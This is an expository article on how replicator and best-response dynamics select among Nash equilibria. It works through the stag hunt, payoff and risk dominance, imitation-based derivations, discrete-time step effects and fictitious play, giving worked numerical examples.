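# Replicator and best-response dynamics as ways of selecting equilibria in normal-form games

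## What does it mean for a learning process to select an equilibrium?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the outcome of one person's choice depends on what others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in his 1950 doctoral thesis that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one. Many games have several, and predicting play in them requires a reason to expect one equilibrium over another. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

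Some theorists explain why players reach a particular equilibrium by assuming that ideally rational players analyse the game and all arrive at the same answer. Others assume that people, firms or animals play the game many times and change their behaviour according to how well it has done, then work out where those changes lead. Most research on this kind of adjustment has focused on two families of rules. Under the replicator dynamic, strategies that earn more than the average become more common in a population. Under best-response learning, players switch to whatever strategy does best against what the others are doing or have done so far.

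### The stag hunt and its three equilibria

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of pure strategies. The players choose simultaneously and independently. One of the smallest games with more than one equilibrium is the stag hunt, which van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, trace to a passage in Rousseau's discourse on inequality. Two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag or a hare. A hunter can catch a hare alone, but a stag takes two. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, writes *h* for the value of a hare and *s* for the larger value of a share in a stag. With *h* = 3 and *s* = 4, a hunter's payoffs are:

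| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

Teamwork has the same structure when one person's effort is wasted unless the others also work. So does deciding whether to take goods to a market when the trip is worthwhile only if other traders come.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and players evaluate it by its expected payoff. Suppose the other hunter goes for the stag with probability *p*. Hunting stag then earns 4*p* on average, and hunting hare earns 3. A best response is a strategy that earns at least as much as any other against what the opponents do. Stag is the only best response when *p* is above 3/4, and hare is the only one when it is below. At exactly 3/4 the two earn the same, so stag, hare and any mixture of them are all best responses.

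In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. A profile *s* is an equilibrium when uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player *i* and every alternative strategy tᵢ, where s₋ᵢ denotes the strategies of everyone except *i*. The equilibrium is strict if each player's strategy is the only best response, so that a player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. The stag hunt has two strict equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player hunts stag with probability 3/4. A mixed equilibrium is never strict, because a player who randomises must be indifferent between the strategies in the mixture.

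The figure of 3/4 measures how confident a hunter must be that the other will hunt stag before stag is worth the risk, not how popular stag is. Sandholm's general formula for the stag share is *h*/*s*, so if stag became more valuable and *s* rose from 4 to 6, the share would fall to 1/2.

From the 1970s, theorists tried to narrow the set of equilibria with refinements, which are extra conditions such as robustness to small mistakes. As van Damme and Carlsson point out, a strict equilibrium passes every established refinement test, so refinements cannot decide between stag and hare in the stag hunt, where both are strict. This is awkward for the usual defence of Nash equilibrium as the outcome of reasoning. In a thesis passage quoted in van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), Nash starts from the principle that a rational prediction should be unique, and adds that players who know the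 prediction should have no reason to depart from it. Stag and hare both meet the second requirement, so a unique prediction needs some further basis for choosing between them.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to devise a procedure that would assign one equilibrium to every game from its mathematical structure alone. Two of their criteria have stayed in use longer than the rest of the procedure, and they select different equilibria in the stag hunt.

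An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Here the stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, because it gives each hunter 4 and the hare equilibrium gives each 3. In a two-by-two coordination game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses the two players would each take by deviating from it. A hunter who deviates from the stag equilibrium gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1, and a hunter who deviates from the hare equilibrium gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant.

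In this game, the product agrees with a simpler test. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so assigns equal probability to stag and hare, expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare. Van Damme also gives a geometrical version, which plots the two hunters' probabilities of hunting stag as a point in a square. Stag is the best response for both hunters only where both probabilities exceed 3/4, which is 1/16 of the area, while hare is the best response for both in 9/16 of it.

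Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the intuition with a bet. If you accept, you win $10,000 if a stranger also accepts and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is a strict equilibrium, and it is better for each of you than both declining. They suspect that many people would still hesitate to accept, even if they could first talk to the stranger.

The criteria can disagree because payoff dominance compares the payoffs at the two equilibria, while risk dominance compares how much a player would lose by deviating from each. If each hunter receives a bonus of 2 whenever the other hunts hare, both hunting hare gives each of them 5 and becomes the payoff-dominant equilibrium. But the bonus doesn't depend on the recipient's own choice, so it doesn't change either hunter's decision: the losses from deviating are still 1 and 3, and stag is still worth hunting only if the other hunter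 will hunt stag with probability above 3/4. Risk dominance is therefore the same in both games, and Harsanyi and Selten made this insensitivity one of the axioms from which they derived it.

Players who learn by comparing how their strategies do against the current behaviour of others respond only to the payoff differences between those strategies. The bonus does not change best responses, and *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) notes that adding a constant to a column of the payoff matrix does not affect the replicator dynamic either. So if one of these processes leads to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the reason cannot be that everyone is better off there.

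Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance first, arguing that rational players can rely on a degree of collective rationality. By van Damme's account, they admitted in their book's postscript that their arguments were not compelling. They were troubled by Robert Aumann's objection about talk before the game. In a stag hunt where hunting hare yields 3 if the other player hunts stag but only 2 if the other hunts hare, a player who plans to hunt hare still gains by persuading the other to hunt stag. Each player will therefore promise to hunt stag whatever they plan to do, and since both know this, the promise carries no information. The objection is weaker when hunting hare always yields 3, because a hare hunter then gains nothing by lying. But it shows that an agreement to play the better equilibrium requires prior trust, which talk may not create.

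### From two players to a population

Nash's thesis contained a second interpretation of equilibrium, which he called the mass-action interpretation and which does not rely on rational analysis. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar, quotes it at length. Each position in the game has a large population of participants, and one member of each population is drawn at random every time the game is played. Participants need not know the structure of the game or be able to reason about it. They only learn from experience how well the various pure strategies do.

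On this reading, a mixed strategy describes the share of a population that plays each pure strategy, so no individual has to randomise. For example, the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt is a population in which three-quarters of the hunters always hunt stag and a quarter always hunt hare. The list of these shares is called the population state. The possible states form a line segment when there are two strategies, a triangle when there are three, and a simplex in general.

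Nash argued that experienced participants will use only strategies that do best against the prevailing frequencies, and that the frequencies must therefore form an equilibrium. The argument assumes that stable frequencies exist, so it supports only the claim that if play settles, it settles at an equilibrium. Determining whether play settles, and at which equilibrium, requires a rule for how play adjusts over time.

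The modeler also has to choose who meets whom, which can change the set of possible outcomes. In a one-population setting, players drawn from a single pool play a symmetric game, in which both have the same strategies and payoffs. In a two-population setting, each role, such as buyer or seller, has its own pool, and the state is a pair of lists. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals contest a resource of value *v*. Each either escalates or only displays, and if both escalate, one is injured and loses *c*, which is greater than *v*. With a single population and no way to tell the contestants apart, the only equilibrium is a mixture in which a share *v*/*c* escalates. With two populations, there are also two strict equilibria, in each of which everyone in one population escalates and everyone in the other only displays.

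The rules of adjustment were developed in several disciplines, mostly independently. Nash's pages on mass action stayed in his unpublished thesis. George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies of play, in a RAND Corporation report of 1949 and a paper of 1951. Brown wanted an algorithm for solving zero-sum games, and Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that his players updated in turn, whereas nearly all later versions have them update simultaneously. The replicator dynamic came from biology. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, used game theory to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to serious injury. Their concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), one that does better than any rare alternative once it is common, is a stricter form of Nash equilibrium,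 a connection they did not see at first. An ESS is a static condition. Taylor and Jonker (1978) added an equation for how the shares of the population using each strategy change, later named the replicator dynamic. Economists took up the subject in the following decade, and Gilboa and Matsui (1991), in *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, described large populations in which a small fraction of people at a time notice the current pattern of behaviour and move to a best response.

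### Three senses of "selection"

Any such rule turns a game into a dynamical system. A rest point is a state that the dynamic does not leave. Hofbauer and Sigmund call a rest point stable if every neighbourhood U of it has a corresponding neighbourhood V such that paths starting in V never leave U. Less formally, paths that start near the rest point stay near it. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, every path that starts close enough converges to it. A rest point can be stable without being asymptotically stable. For example, if both strategies always earned the same, no share would ever change, so every state would be stable but none would attract any other. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which the dynamic converges to it.

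In the one-population stag hunt, consider any rule that increases the share of the population playing whichever strategy currently earns more. The share hunting stag rises towards 1 if it starts above 3/4 and falls towards 0 if it starts below 3/4, so all-stag and all-hare are both asymptotically stable. The mixed state at 3/4 is a rest point, but it is unstable because any small deviation from it grows.

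Saying that a dynamic "selects" an equilibrium may mean any of three things. The weakest is that the dynamic rules out unstable equilibria. In the stag hunt, this removes the mixed equilibrium. Gilboa and Matsui explain why for a similar coordination game: once behaviour drifts towards one side and people notice, they have reason to follow. The mixed equilibrium of one-population Hawk-Dove is stable, because escalators earn less than displayers when their share exceeds *v*/*c*, so departures from the mixture correct themselves. Stability alone cannot decide between stag and hare, because both are strict equilibria and, as Hofbauer states in *Equilibrium Selection*, every strict equilibrium is an attractor for every evolutionary or adaptive dynamic.

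Selection can also mean that the starting state determines the equilibrium. A population that begins with 80 per cent stag hunters ends with all of them hunting stag, and one that begins with 70 per cent ends with none. This prediction is definite but depends on history, so two villages with identical payoffs may end up with different customs. The basins reflect risk dominance. Hare is the better choice against an even split, so its basin must cover more than half of the segment, and here it covers three-quarters. Hare would therefore be three times as likely as stag if all starting states were equally likely, but nothing in the dynamic makes them so. In some games, there are also states that lie in no equilibrium's basin. Gilboa and Matsui construct a three-strategy game in which play circles for ever around its only equilibrium, and *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026)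 gives a test for which cycles are stable.

In the most ambitious sense, a learning process selects an equilibrium if it reaches the same one in the long run wherever it starts. Harsanyi and Selten wanted to derive such a choice from reasoning alone. A deterministic dynamic with two asymptotically stable states cannot make it, because something has to move the population from one basin to the other. That is usually assumed to be a small rate of random error or experimentation. Van Damme cites models from the early 1990s in which such errors select only the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, because its basin is larger and so harder to leave by accident. In the stag hunt, a village of stag hunters moves to hunting hare once slightly more than a quarter of them switch at the same time, whereas the reverse move takes more than three-quarters.

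## How does the replicator dynamic change strategy shares, and where can it stop?

Any rule that favours the better-paid strategy takes a one-population stag hunt to all-stag or all-hare. To know how fast the shares move, or what happens in games with more strategies, we need a specific rule. Under the replicator dynamic, the percentage growth rate of a strategy's share equals its payoff minus the population's average payoff:

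dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [uᵢ(x) − ū(x)]

Here xᵢ is the share of the population playing strategy *i*, and uᵢ(x) is that strategy's average payoff against a random opponent when the population state is x. The population's average payoff ū(x) is the sum of xⱼuⱼ(x) over all strategies *j*. Taylor and Jonker wrote the equation for animals that inherit their behaviour, and economists later derived it for people who copy one another.

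### Reproduction and imitation

Suppose a strategy's payoff is the net number of offspring per animal per unit of time, and offspring inherit their parent's strategy. The number of animals using strategy *i* then grows at a percentage rate equal to the strategy's payoff, uᵢ, while the whole population grows at the average rate ū. The growth rate of a fraction is the growth rate of its numerator minus that of its denominator, so the share xᵢ grows at the rate uᵢ − ū. The number of animals using a strategy can therefore rise while its share falls, if the rest of the population grows faster. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that strict inheritance holds only for organisms that clone themselves. A model of sexual reproduction must also include genes.

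*Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015) derives the replicator equation from imitation. Players occasionally reconsider their strategy by picking someone at random and comparing payoffs. If the other person's strategy has a higher payoff, the player adopts it with a probability proportional to the difference, and otherwise changes nothing. Players of *i* observe players of *j* at a rate proportional to xᵢxⱼ, and vice versa. Players switch only to the strategy with the higher payoff, so the net flow from *j* to *i* is xᵢxⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ), which is negative when *j* has the higher payoff. Summing over all *j* gives xᵢ(uᵢ − ū), the right-hand side of the replicator equation.

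In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) offered a reason why people might copy in proportion to the payoff gap. He considered people who repeatedly choose among actions with random payoffs. They know the range of possible payoffs, see what one other person did and earned, and remember nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the payoff distributions and whatever others do. Under any such rule, people change action only by copying, and when two people observe each other, the difference between their probabilities of switching must be proportional to the difference between their payoffs.

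Copying anyone who did better can move a population towards the action with the lower average payoff. Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a risky one pays 20 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 8. The safe action does better in 60 per cent of comparisons, so the population drifts towards it. Now suppose people copy someone who did better with a probability equal to the payoff gap divided by the payoff range of 20. A safe player who observes a risky one switches with probability 0.4 × 15/20 = 0.30, and a risky player who observes a safe one switches with probability 0.6 × 5/20 = 0.15. The difference, 0.15, equals the difference between the average payoffs, 3, divided by 20, because this rule accounts for the size of each payoff gap as well as how often it occurs.

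Schlag showed that no rule passing the test raises expected payoffs faster than this one, and that it involves the least switching among the equally fast rules. The argument depends on these people knowing little. Schlag notes that someone who knew the game and the current distribution of actions would do better to switch straight to a best response.

Other kinds of imitation lead to other equations. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that if players always adopt a better-paid strategy they observe, a strategy's share grows when its payoff exceeds the median payoff in the population, whereas under the replicator dynamic it must exceed the mean. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) shows more generally that copying at a rate that is not linear in the payoff gap does not produce the replicator equation, even in an infinite population.

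Real populations are finite, so their shares move in random jumps. The equation describes their average motion. Over any fixed period, the shares in a large enough population stay close to the equation's solution with probability near one, by a theorem that Sandholm credits to Kurtz, but the theorem does not extend to an infinite horizon.

### The stag hunt in one pool and in two

With two strategies, the average payoff is a mixture of just two numbers and the equation simplifies. If x is the share hunting stag, then dx/dt = x(1 − x)(u_stag − u_hare). Stag earns 4x and hare earns 3, so

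dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3).

At x = 0.8, stag earns 3.2 and its share rises at 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 per unit of time. At x = 0.7, it earns 2.8 and its share falls at 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042. The share changes faster at 0.7, even though the payoff gap is 0.2 in both cases, because the population is more evenly mixed and hunters more often observe someone who hunts differently. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly everyone hunts the same way.

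If each role has its own pool, players earn their payoffs against the other pool but compete for share within their own. Let x and y be the shares in the two pools, and let the matrices A and B hold the two roles' payoffs, with the first role's strategies as rows in both. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the equations as

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay] and dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ [(Bᵀx)ⱼ − x·By].

The bracket is again a strategy's payoff minus the average payoff in its own pool. In the stag hunt, with x and y as the two pools' stag shares, the equations become dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 3) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(4x − 3). The two pools can therefore move in opposite directions. If 90 per cent of the first pool and 60 per cent of the second hunt stag, the first pool's stag share falls at a rate of 0.054 because its members meet too many hare hunters. The second pool's stag share rises at a rate of 0.144.

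### Ratios of shares and the fate of dominated strategies

The growth rates of any two strategies contain the same average payoff, which cancels when we subtract one from the other. For strategies *i* and *j* that are both in use,

d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = uᵢ(x) − uⱼ(x).

The logarithm of the ratio of two shares changes at a rate exactly equal to the difference between their payoffs, whatever the other shares are. In the stag hunt, the log ratio of stag to hare hunters changes at rate 4x − 3, which is close to 1 when nearly everyone hunts stag and close to −3 when nearly everyone hunts hare. The sizes of these rates, 1 and 3, are the losses from deviating that define risk dominance, and they set the speed of the final approach to each equilibrium. Near all stag, the share of hare hunters shrinks in proportion to e^(−t), and near all hare, the share of stag hunters shrinks in proportion to e^(−3t).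 Integrating the equation shows that a population starting at 0.8 takes about 5.0 units of time to reach 99 per cent stag, while one starting at 0.7 falls to 1 per cent stag in about 3.8 units, despite having much further to go.

One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns more in every population state. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Defecting then earns 1 more than cooperating in every population state, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of *e* in each unit of time.

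In general the payoff gap varies with the state, but Sandholm (2013), in *Technical supplement to "Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics"*, proves that the dominated strategy still dies out. Payoffs are continuous and the simplex is closed and bounded, so a gap that is always positive has a positive minimum *c*. If *j* strictly dominates *i*, the log ratio therefore falls at a rate of at least *c*, and

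xᵢ(t)/xⱼ(t) ≤ [xᵢ(0)/xⱼ(0)] e^(−ct).

Since xⱼ is never more than 1, xᵢ must go to zero. The proof works from any interior start, where every strategy has a positive share.

Sometimes a mixture dominates strategy *i* but no pure strategy does. If the mixture gives strategy *j* the weight qⱼ, we can replace ln xⱼ in the log ratio with the weighted sum Σ qⱼ ln xⱼ. The weights add to 1, so the average payoff cancels as before, and ln xᵢ − Σ qⱼ ln xⱼ falls at a rate of at least *c*. The weighted sum is never positive, so xᵢ again goes to zero.

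Rational players can go further. Once they have ruled out the dominated strategies, they may find others that are dominated in the game that remains, and rule those out too. The replicator dynamic eliminates them in the same order without anyone doing the reasoning. Take three strategies with these payoffs:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
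| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C always earns 2 less than A, so it dies out. B earns less than A except against C. If *c* now stands for the share playing C, the log ratio of B to A changes at rate 4*c* − 1, so B gains on A as long as C makes up more than a quarter of the population. As C dies out, its share eventually stays below a quarter and the log ratio falls at nearly 1 per unit of time, so B dies out too. The same argument works for any number of rounds of elimination, because a strategy that is strictly worse when certain others are absent is also strictly worse when they are rare enough.

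The interior start is essential, as an example from Sandholm shows. One strategy always yields a payoff of 1, another always yields 2, and a third yields 4 against the second but 0 against the first or itself. If nobody plays the strategy that yields 2, the strategy that yields 1 takes over the whole population, even though the missing strategy strictly dominates it. If a tiny share of the population initially plays the strategy that yields 2, the dominated strategy can still come close to taking over before it declines.

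### Absent strategies and rest points

A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, however well it would do. In the biological model there are no parents to pass it on, and in the imitation model nobody is using it, so nobody can copy it. A positive share can approach zero but can't reach it in finite time, because payoffs are bounded and the share therefore shrinks at a bounded percentage rate. The set of strategies in use is therefore the same at every moment.

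The state stops moving exactly when all the strategies in use earn the same payoff, so every state in which the whole population plays one strategy is a rest point. At an interior rest point, where every strategy is in use, equal payoffs give linear equations that usually have at most one solution with positive shares. Chen, Yi and Ma (2026), in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, derive a test for when there is exactly one such solution. For a two-strategy game to have exactly one, each strategy must be the better reply to itself, or each must be the worse reply. The stag hunt, with its interior rest point at 3/4, is of the first kind.

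Some rest points are not Nash equilibria. Four results relate the two, and the converse of each is false. Hofbauer and Sigmund present these results as the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory.

Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. In equilibrium, all strategies in use are best responses to the population state, so they earn the same payoff and their shares don't change. But a rest point need not be a Nash equilibrium, because it only requires the strategies in use to earn the same payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population made up entirely of cooperators is at rest, but it is not a Nash equilibrium because a single defector would earn 3 while the others earn 2.

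A strict equilibrium is asymptotically stable. If strategy *k* is the only best response when everyone plays *k*, it also earns more than every other strategy in all nearby states. The ratio of each other strategy's share to xₖ then falls exponentially. As these ratios fall, xₖ rises, so the state stays in the region where *k* earns the most and converges to the equilibrium. The converse is false, because the mixed equilibrium of one-population Hawk-Dove is asymptotically stable and a mixed equilibrium is never strict. The share that escalates, x, changes at the rate x(1 − x)(*v* − *cx*)/2, where *c* is again the cost of injury, so it returns to *v*/*c* from either side. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that with two separate populations, only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable.

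If a path that starts in the interior converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. If the limit were not an equilibrium, some strategy would earn more than the average there, and by continuity it would beat the average by at least some fixed margin at every late enough point on the path. Its share starts positive, so it would grow exponentially forever, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1. This proves Nash's mass-action conclusion for a specific rule, the replicator dynamic.

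Some Nash equilibria are not limits of interior paths. If the value of a stag falls from 4 to 3, the same as a hare, all-stag is still an equilibrium because a hunter who switches to hare gains nothing. But the stag share x now changes at the rate −3x(1 − x)², which is negative whenever both strategies are in use, so even a population that starts with 99 per cent stag hunters ends up hunting hare.

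Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. At a rest point that is not an equilibrium, some absent strategy would earn more than the average. If that strategy is introduced at a tiny share, its share grows exponentially for as long as the state stays near the rest point, so the state must eventually move away. Some Nash equilibria are unstable, however, such as the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt.

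A population can take a long time to move away from a rest point that is not an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the log ratio of defectors to cooperators rises by 1 per unit of time. Defectors who start as 1 per cent of the population need 4.6 units to reach half, and those who start as one in a million need 13.8. An observer could easily mistake a population of cooperators for one at equilibrium. Sandholm argues that, under imitation in general, rest points that are not equilibria are poor long-run predictions, but populations leave them slowly.

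These results hold for any smooth imitation rule under which strategies with higher payoffs have higher percentage growth rates, not just for the replicator equation. But they do not guarantee that a path converges.

### Discrete time and the size of the step

Animals often breed in seasons and people may revise their choices at intervals, so it matters whether the results survive when shares change in steps. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare three discrete models with a step of length δ:

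| Model | Share of strategy *i* after one step |
|---|---|
| Reproduction | xᵢ(1 + δuᵢ)/(1 + δū) |
| Proportional imitation | xᵢ + δxᵢ(uᵢ − ū) |
| Exponential weights | xᵢe^(δuᵢ)/Σ xⱼe^(δuⱼ) |

Exponential weights is a learning algorithm that keeps a running total of each strategy's payoffs and chooses each strategy with probability proportional to the exponential of its total. All three models have the same rest points as the replicator dynamic and approach it as δ goes to zero.

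The log-ratio identity still holds exactly under exponential weights, where each step changes ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) by δ(uᵢ − uⱼ). Strictly dominated strategies therefore die out whatever the step size. In the reproduction model, each step changes the log ratio by ln(1 + δuᵢ) − ln(1 + δuⱼ), so a strategy still dies out if a single pure strategy dominates it. But a strategy with a steady payoff can survive even if a mixture of strategies with more erratic payoffs dominates it, because the logarithm is concave and uneven payoffs therefore produce less log growth than a steady payoff with the same average.

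Long steps can also prevent convergence. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos study a game in which players want to differ. The payoff is *p* for choosing A against B, 1 − *p* for choosing B against A, and zero for matching choices. In continuous time, the share playing A converges to *p* from every interior start. Near *p*, one step of the reproduction model multiplies a small deviation by 1/(1 + δ*p*(1 − *p*)), which is between 0 and 1, and the model converges for every step size. Under imitation and exponential weights, the multiplier is 1 − δ*p*(1 − *p*). Once δ exceeds 2/(*p*(1 − *p*)), each step overshoots *p* by more than the original deviation, so nearby states move away from the equilibrium.

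What happens next depends on the model and on *p*. With exponential weights and *p* = 1/2, almost every path settles into an alternation between two states. For any other *p*, a long enough step produces chaos in the sense of Li and Yorke, meaning that the paths from any two starting states in some uncountable set come arbitrarily close and separate again infinitely often. Imitation becomes chaotic only if *p* is fairly close to 1/2. If *p* is below 1/3 or above 2/3, imitation converges for every step size that keeps the shares between 0 and 1. At *p* = 0.45, the equilibrium loses stability at a step of about 8.1 in both models. Cycles of period three, a standard sign of chaos, appear at a step of about 12.5 under imitation but only at about 55.5 under exponential weights.

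This kind of overshooting does not happen in the stag hunt. Under exponential weights, the log ratio of stag to hare hunters changes by δ(4x − 3) in each step, so it rises when x is above 3/4 and falls when x is below 3/4. A longer step only brings the population to the same equilibrium sooner.

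## How does best-response learning work in discrete and continuous time?

In best-response learning, players compare all their strategies and switch to whichever does best. They may respond to the other players' latest actions, to the whole record of play or to the current state of a large population. Under the replicator dynamic, by contrast, a strategy spreads only through the people who already use it.

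### Taking turns and moving together

In alternating best response, two players start with any pair of actions and take turns. On each turn, one player switches to a best response to the other's current action, or keeps their own action if it already is one. They continue until neither wants to switch. In simultaneous best response, both players choose at the same time, each playing a best response to the other's action in the previous round.

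Suppose one hunter starts on stag and the other on hare. If they take turns best-responding, they reach an equilibrium after one move. Both hunt hare if the stag hunter moves first, and both hunt stag if the hare hunter does. If they move simultaneously, each switches to what the other was hunting, so they stay mismatched and keep swapping forever. Each gets 0 and 3 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.5, whereas always hunting hare would have guaranteed 3.

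Both rules can come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium, as *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) points out. If each player always uses a single action, that equilibrium must be pure, so neither rule can settle at the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt. With more than two players, the modeller must also decide who moves next. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, found that this order hardly affects convergence in some classes of games but greatly affects it across games as a whole.

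The hunters keep swapping forever only if they always switch at the same time. If each independently reconsidered with probability one-half in each round, every mismatched round would have an even chance of ending the mismatch, because exactly one of them might switch. Sandholm gives a more general reason to assume that people reconsider only occasionally. Responding to what others are doing now makes most sense when others change slowly, because a strategy that does well now will probably still do well a little later.

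### Responding to the whole record

In fictitious play, the first round is arbitrary. Each player then works out how often the opponent has used each action so far, plays a best response to those frequencies, and adds the new round to the record. Let x(t) be the list of one player's frequencies after *t* rounds, and let a(t + 1) be that player's next action, written as a list with 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. The record then changes by

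x(t + 1) − x(t) = [a(t + 1) − x(t)]/(t + 1).

The table shows what the two hunters do under each discrete rule if they choose different actions in the first round. In the alternating column, the stag hunter moves first.

| Round | Alternating | Simultaneous | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | stag, hare | stag, hare | stag, hare |
| **2** | hare, hare | hare, stag | hare, stag |
| **3** | hare, hare | stag, hare | hare, hare |
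| **4** | hare, hare | hare, stag | hare, hare |

Fictitious play begins like simultaneous best response, because after one round the record contains only the last action. After two rounds, each hunter has hunted stag half of the time. That is below 3/4, so both hunt hare from the third round on, and the frequency of stag in each record falls as 1/*t*.

In Brown's original version, the second player takes the first player's latest action into account before choosing. The second hunter therefore matches the first hunter's opening move, and the two choose the same action in every round. Berger cites mismatched starts in coordination games as an example of the problems that simultaneous updating causes.

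Players can find a best response by adding up what each of their actions would have earned against the opponent's past moves and choosing the action with the highest total. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) describes alternating fictitious play this way. Players don't have to calculate the frequencies of those moves, because dividing the totals by the number of rounds gives each action's average payoff against the frequencies and doesn't change which action is highest.

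Frequencies can converge to an equilibrium even when the players never manage to play it. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, give this example, in which each cell lists the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, √2 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | √2, 1 |

The row player chooses Left if the column player's frequency of Left is above √2/(1 + √2) (about 0.586). The column player chooses Right if the row player's frequency of Right is above the same number. If the first round is a mismatch, these two frequencies start out equal, so the players switch at the same time and stay mismatched in every later round. They never face a tie, because the threshold is irrational and frequencies are rational. The frequencies approach the mixed equilibrium, in which each player expects to earn 0.586 per round, but neither player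 earns anything in any round.

Play cannot get stuck this way in the stag hunt. Each hunter chooses stag only if the other's stag frequency is above 3/4, and repeated mismatches bring both frequencies below that threshold.

### A population that adjusts continuously

The best-response dynamic describes a large population in which people reconsider at a steady rate. During a short interval of length d*t*, a fraction d*t* of the users of each strategy reconsider, and all of them adopt a best response to the current population state x. If BR(x) is the set of best responses, including mixtures, the rule is

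dx/dt ∈ BR(x) − x.

In the one-population stag hunt, hare is the best response if the stag share starts at 0.7. Stag hunters who reconsider switch to hare, and hare hunters keep hunting hare. The stag share therefore falls at a rate equal to its current value and is 0.7e^(−t) after *t* units of time. If the stag share starts at 0.8, stag is the best response, so the hare share shrinks in the same way and the stag share is 1 − 0.2e^(−t).

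Under the best-response dynamic, a population that starts at 0.8 takes about 3.0 units of time to reach 99 per cent stag, and one that starts at 0.7 takes about 4.2 to fall to 1 per cent. Under the replicator dynamic, the fall to hare was faster than the rise to stag because the payoff gap is larger near all-hare. The best-response dynamic depends only on which strategy has the higher payoff, not on the size of the gap. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) notes that multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant leaves best responses, and so fictitious play, unchanged. Under the replicator dynamic with two pools, the same change would speed up one pool relative to the other.

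As long as a single strategy *b* remains the only best response, the solution is

x(t) = (1 − e^(−t))b + e^(−t)x(0).

This is a weighted average of the starting state and the state in which everyone plays *b*, so the path is a straight line between them. Sandholm notes that the state slows down as it approaches the corner. If another strategy becomes the best response on the way, the path turns and runs straight toward that strategy's corner.

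The three-strategy game from the previous section has a path with one such turn. B is the best response while C's share is above a quarter, and A is the best response once it is below. If everyone starts on C, the state moves towards all-B until C's share has fallen to a quarter, which takes ln 4, or about 1.39, units of time. The state then turns and moves in a straight line towards all-A.

Nobody played A or B at the start, so under the replicator dynamic the population would have stayed on C forever. Under the best-response dynamic, people can adopt strategies they have never seen anyone use, which is why Hofbauer and Sigmund call it innovative. Its only rest points are Nash equilibria, because the state can stay at x only if x belongs to BR(x), which is the definition of an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators begins to defect at once, and half of it has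 switched after ln 2 (about 0.69) units of time.

### Ties and multiple paths

The rule uses ∈ instead of an equals sign because a state can have more than one best response. At a stag share of exactly 3/4, where stag and hare tie, the share may change at any rate from −3/4 to 1/4. The rule is therefore a differential inclusion, which can allow a set of velocities at a state, whereas a differential equation gives only one. At least one path exists from every starting state because the set of best responses is never empty, contains every mixture of its members and varies regularly enough with the state. A path must satisfy the rule at almost every moment, but not at a corner, where it has no single direction.

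Under the best-response dynamic, a population that starts with a stag share of 3/4 can stay there forever or leave for either pure equilibrium at any time. Under the replicator dynamic, it can only stay. It stays under the best-response dynamic only if three-quarters of the people who reconsider choose stag, although none of them has a reason to maintain that proportion. Gilboa and Matsui also allowed for imperfect perception by letting people respond to a state slightly different from the true one. A population close enough to 3/4 can then move either way.

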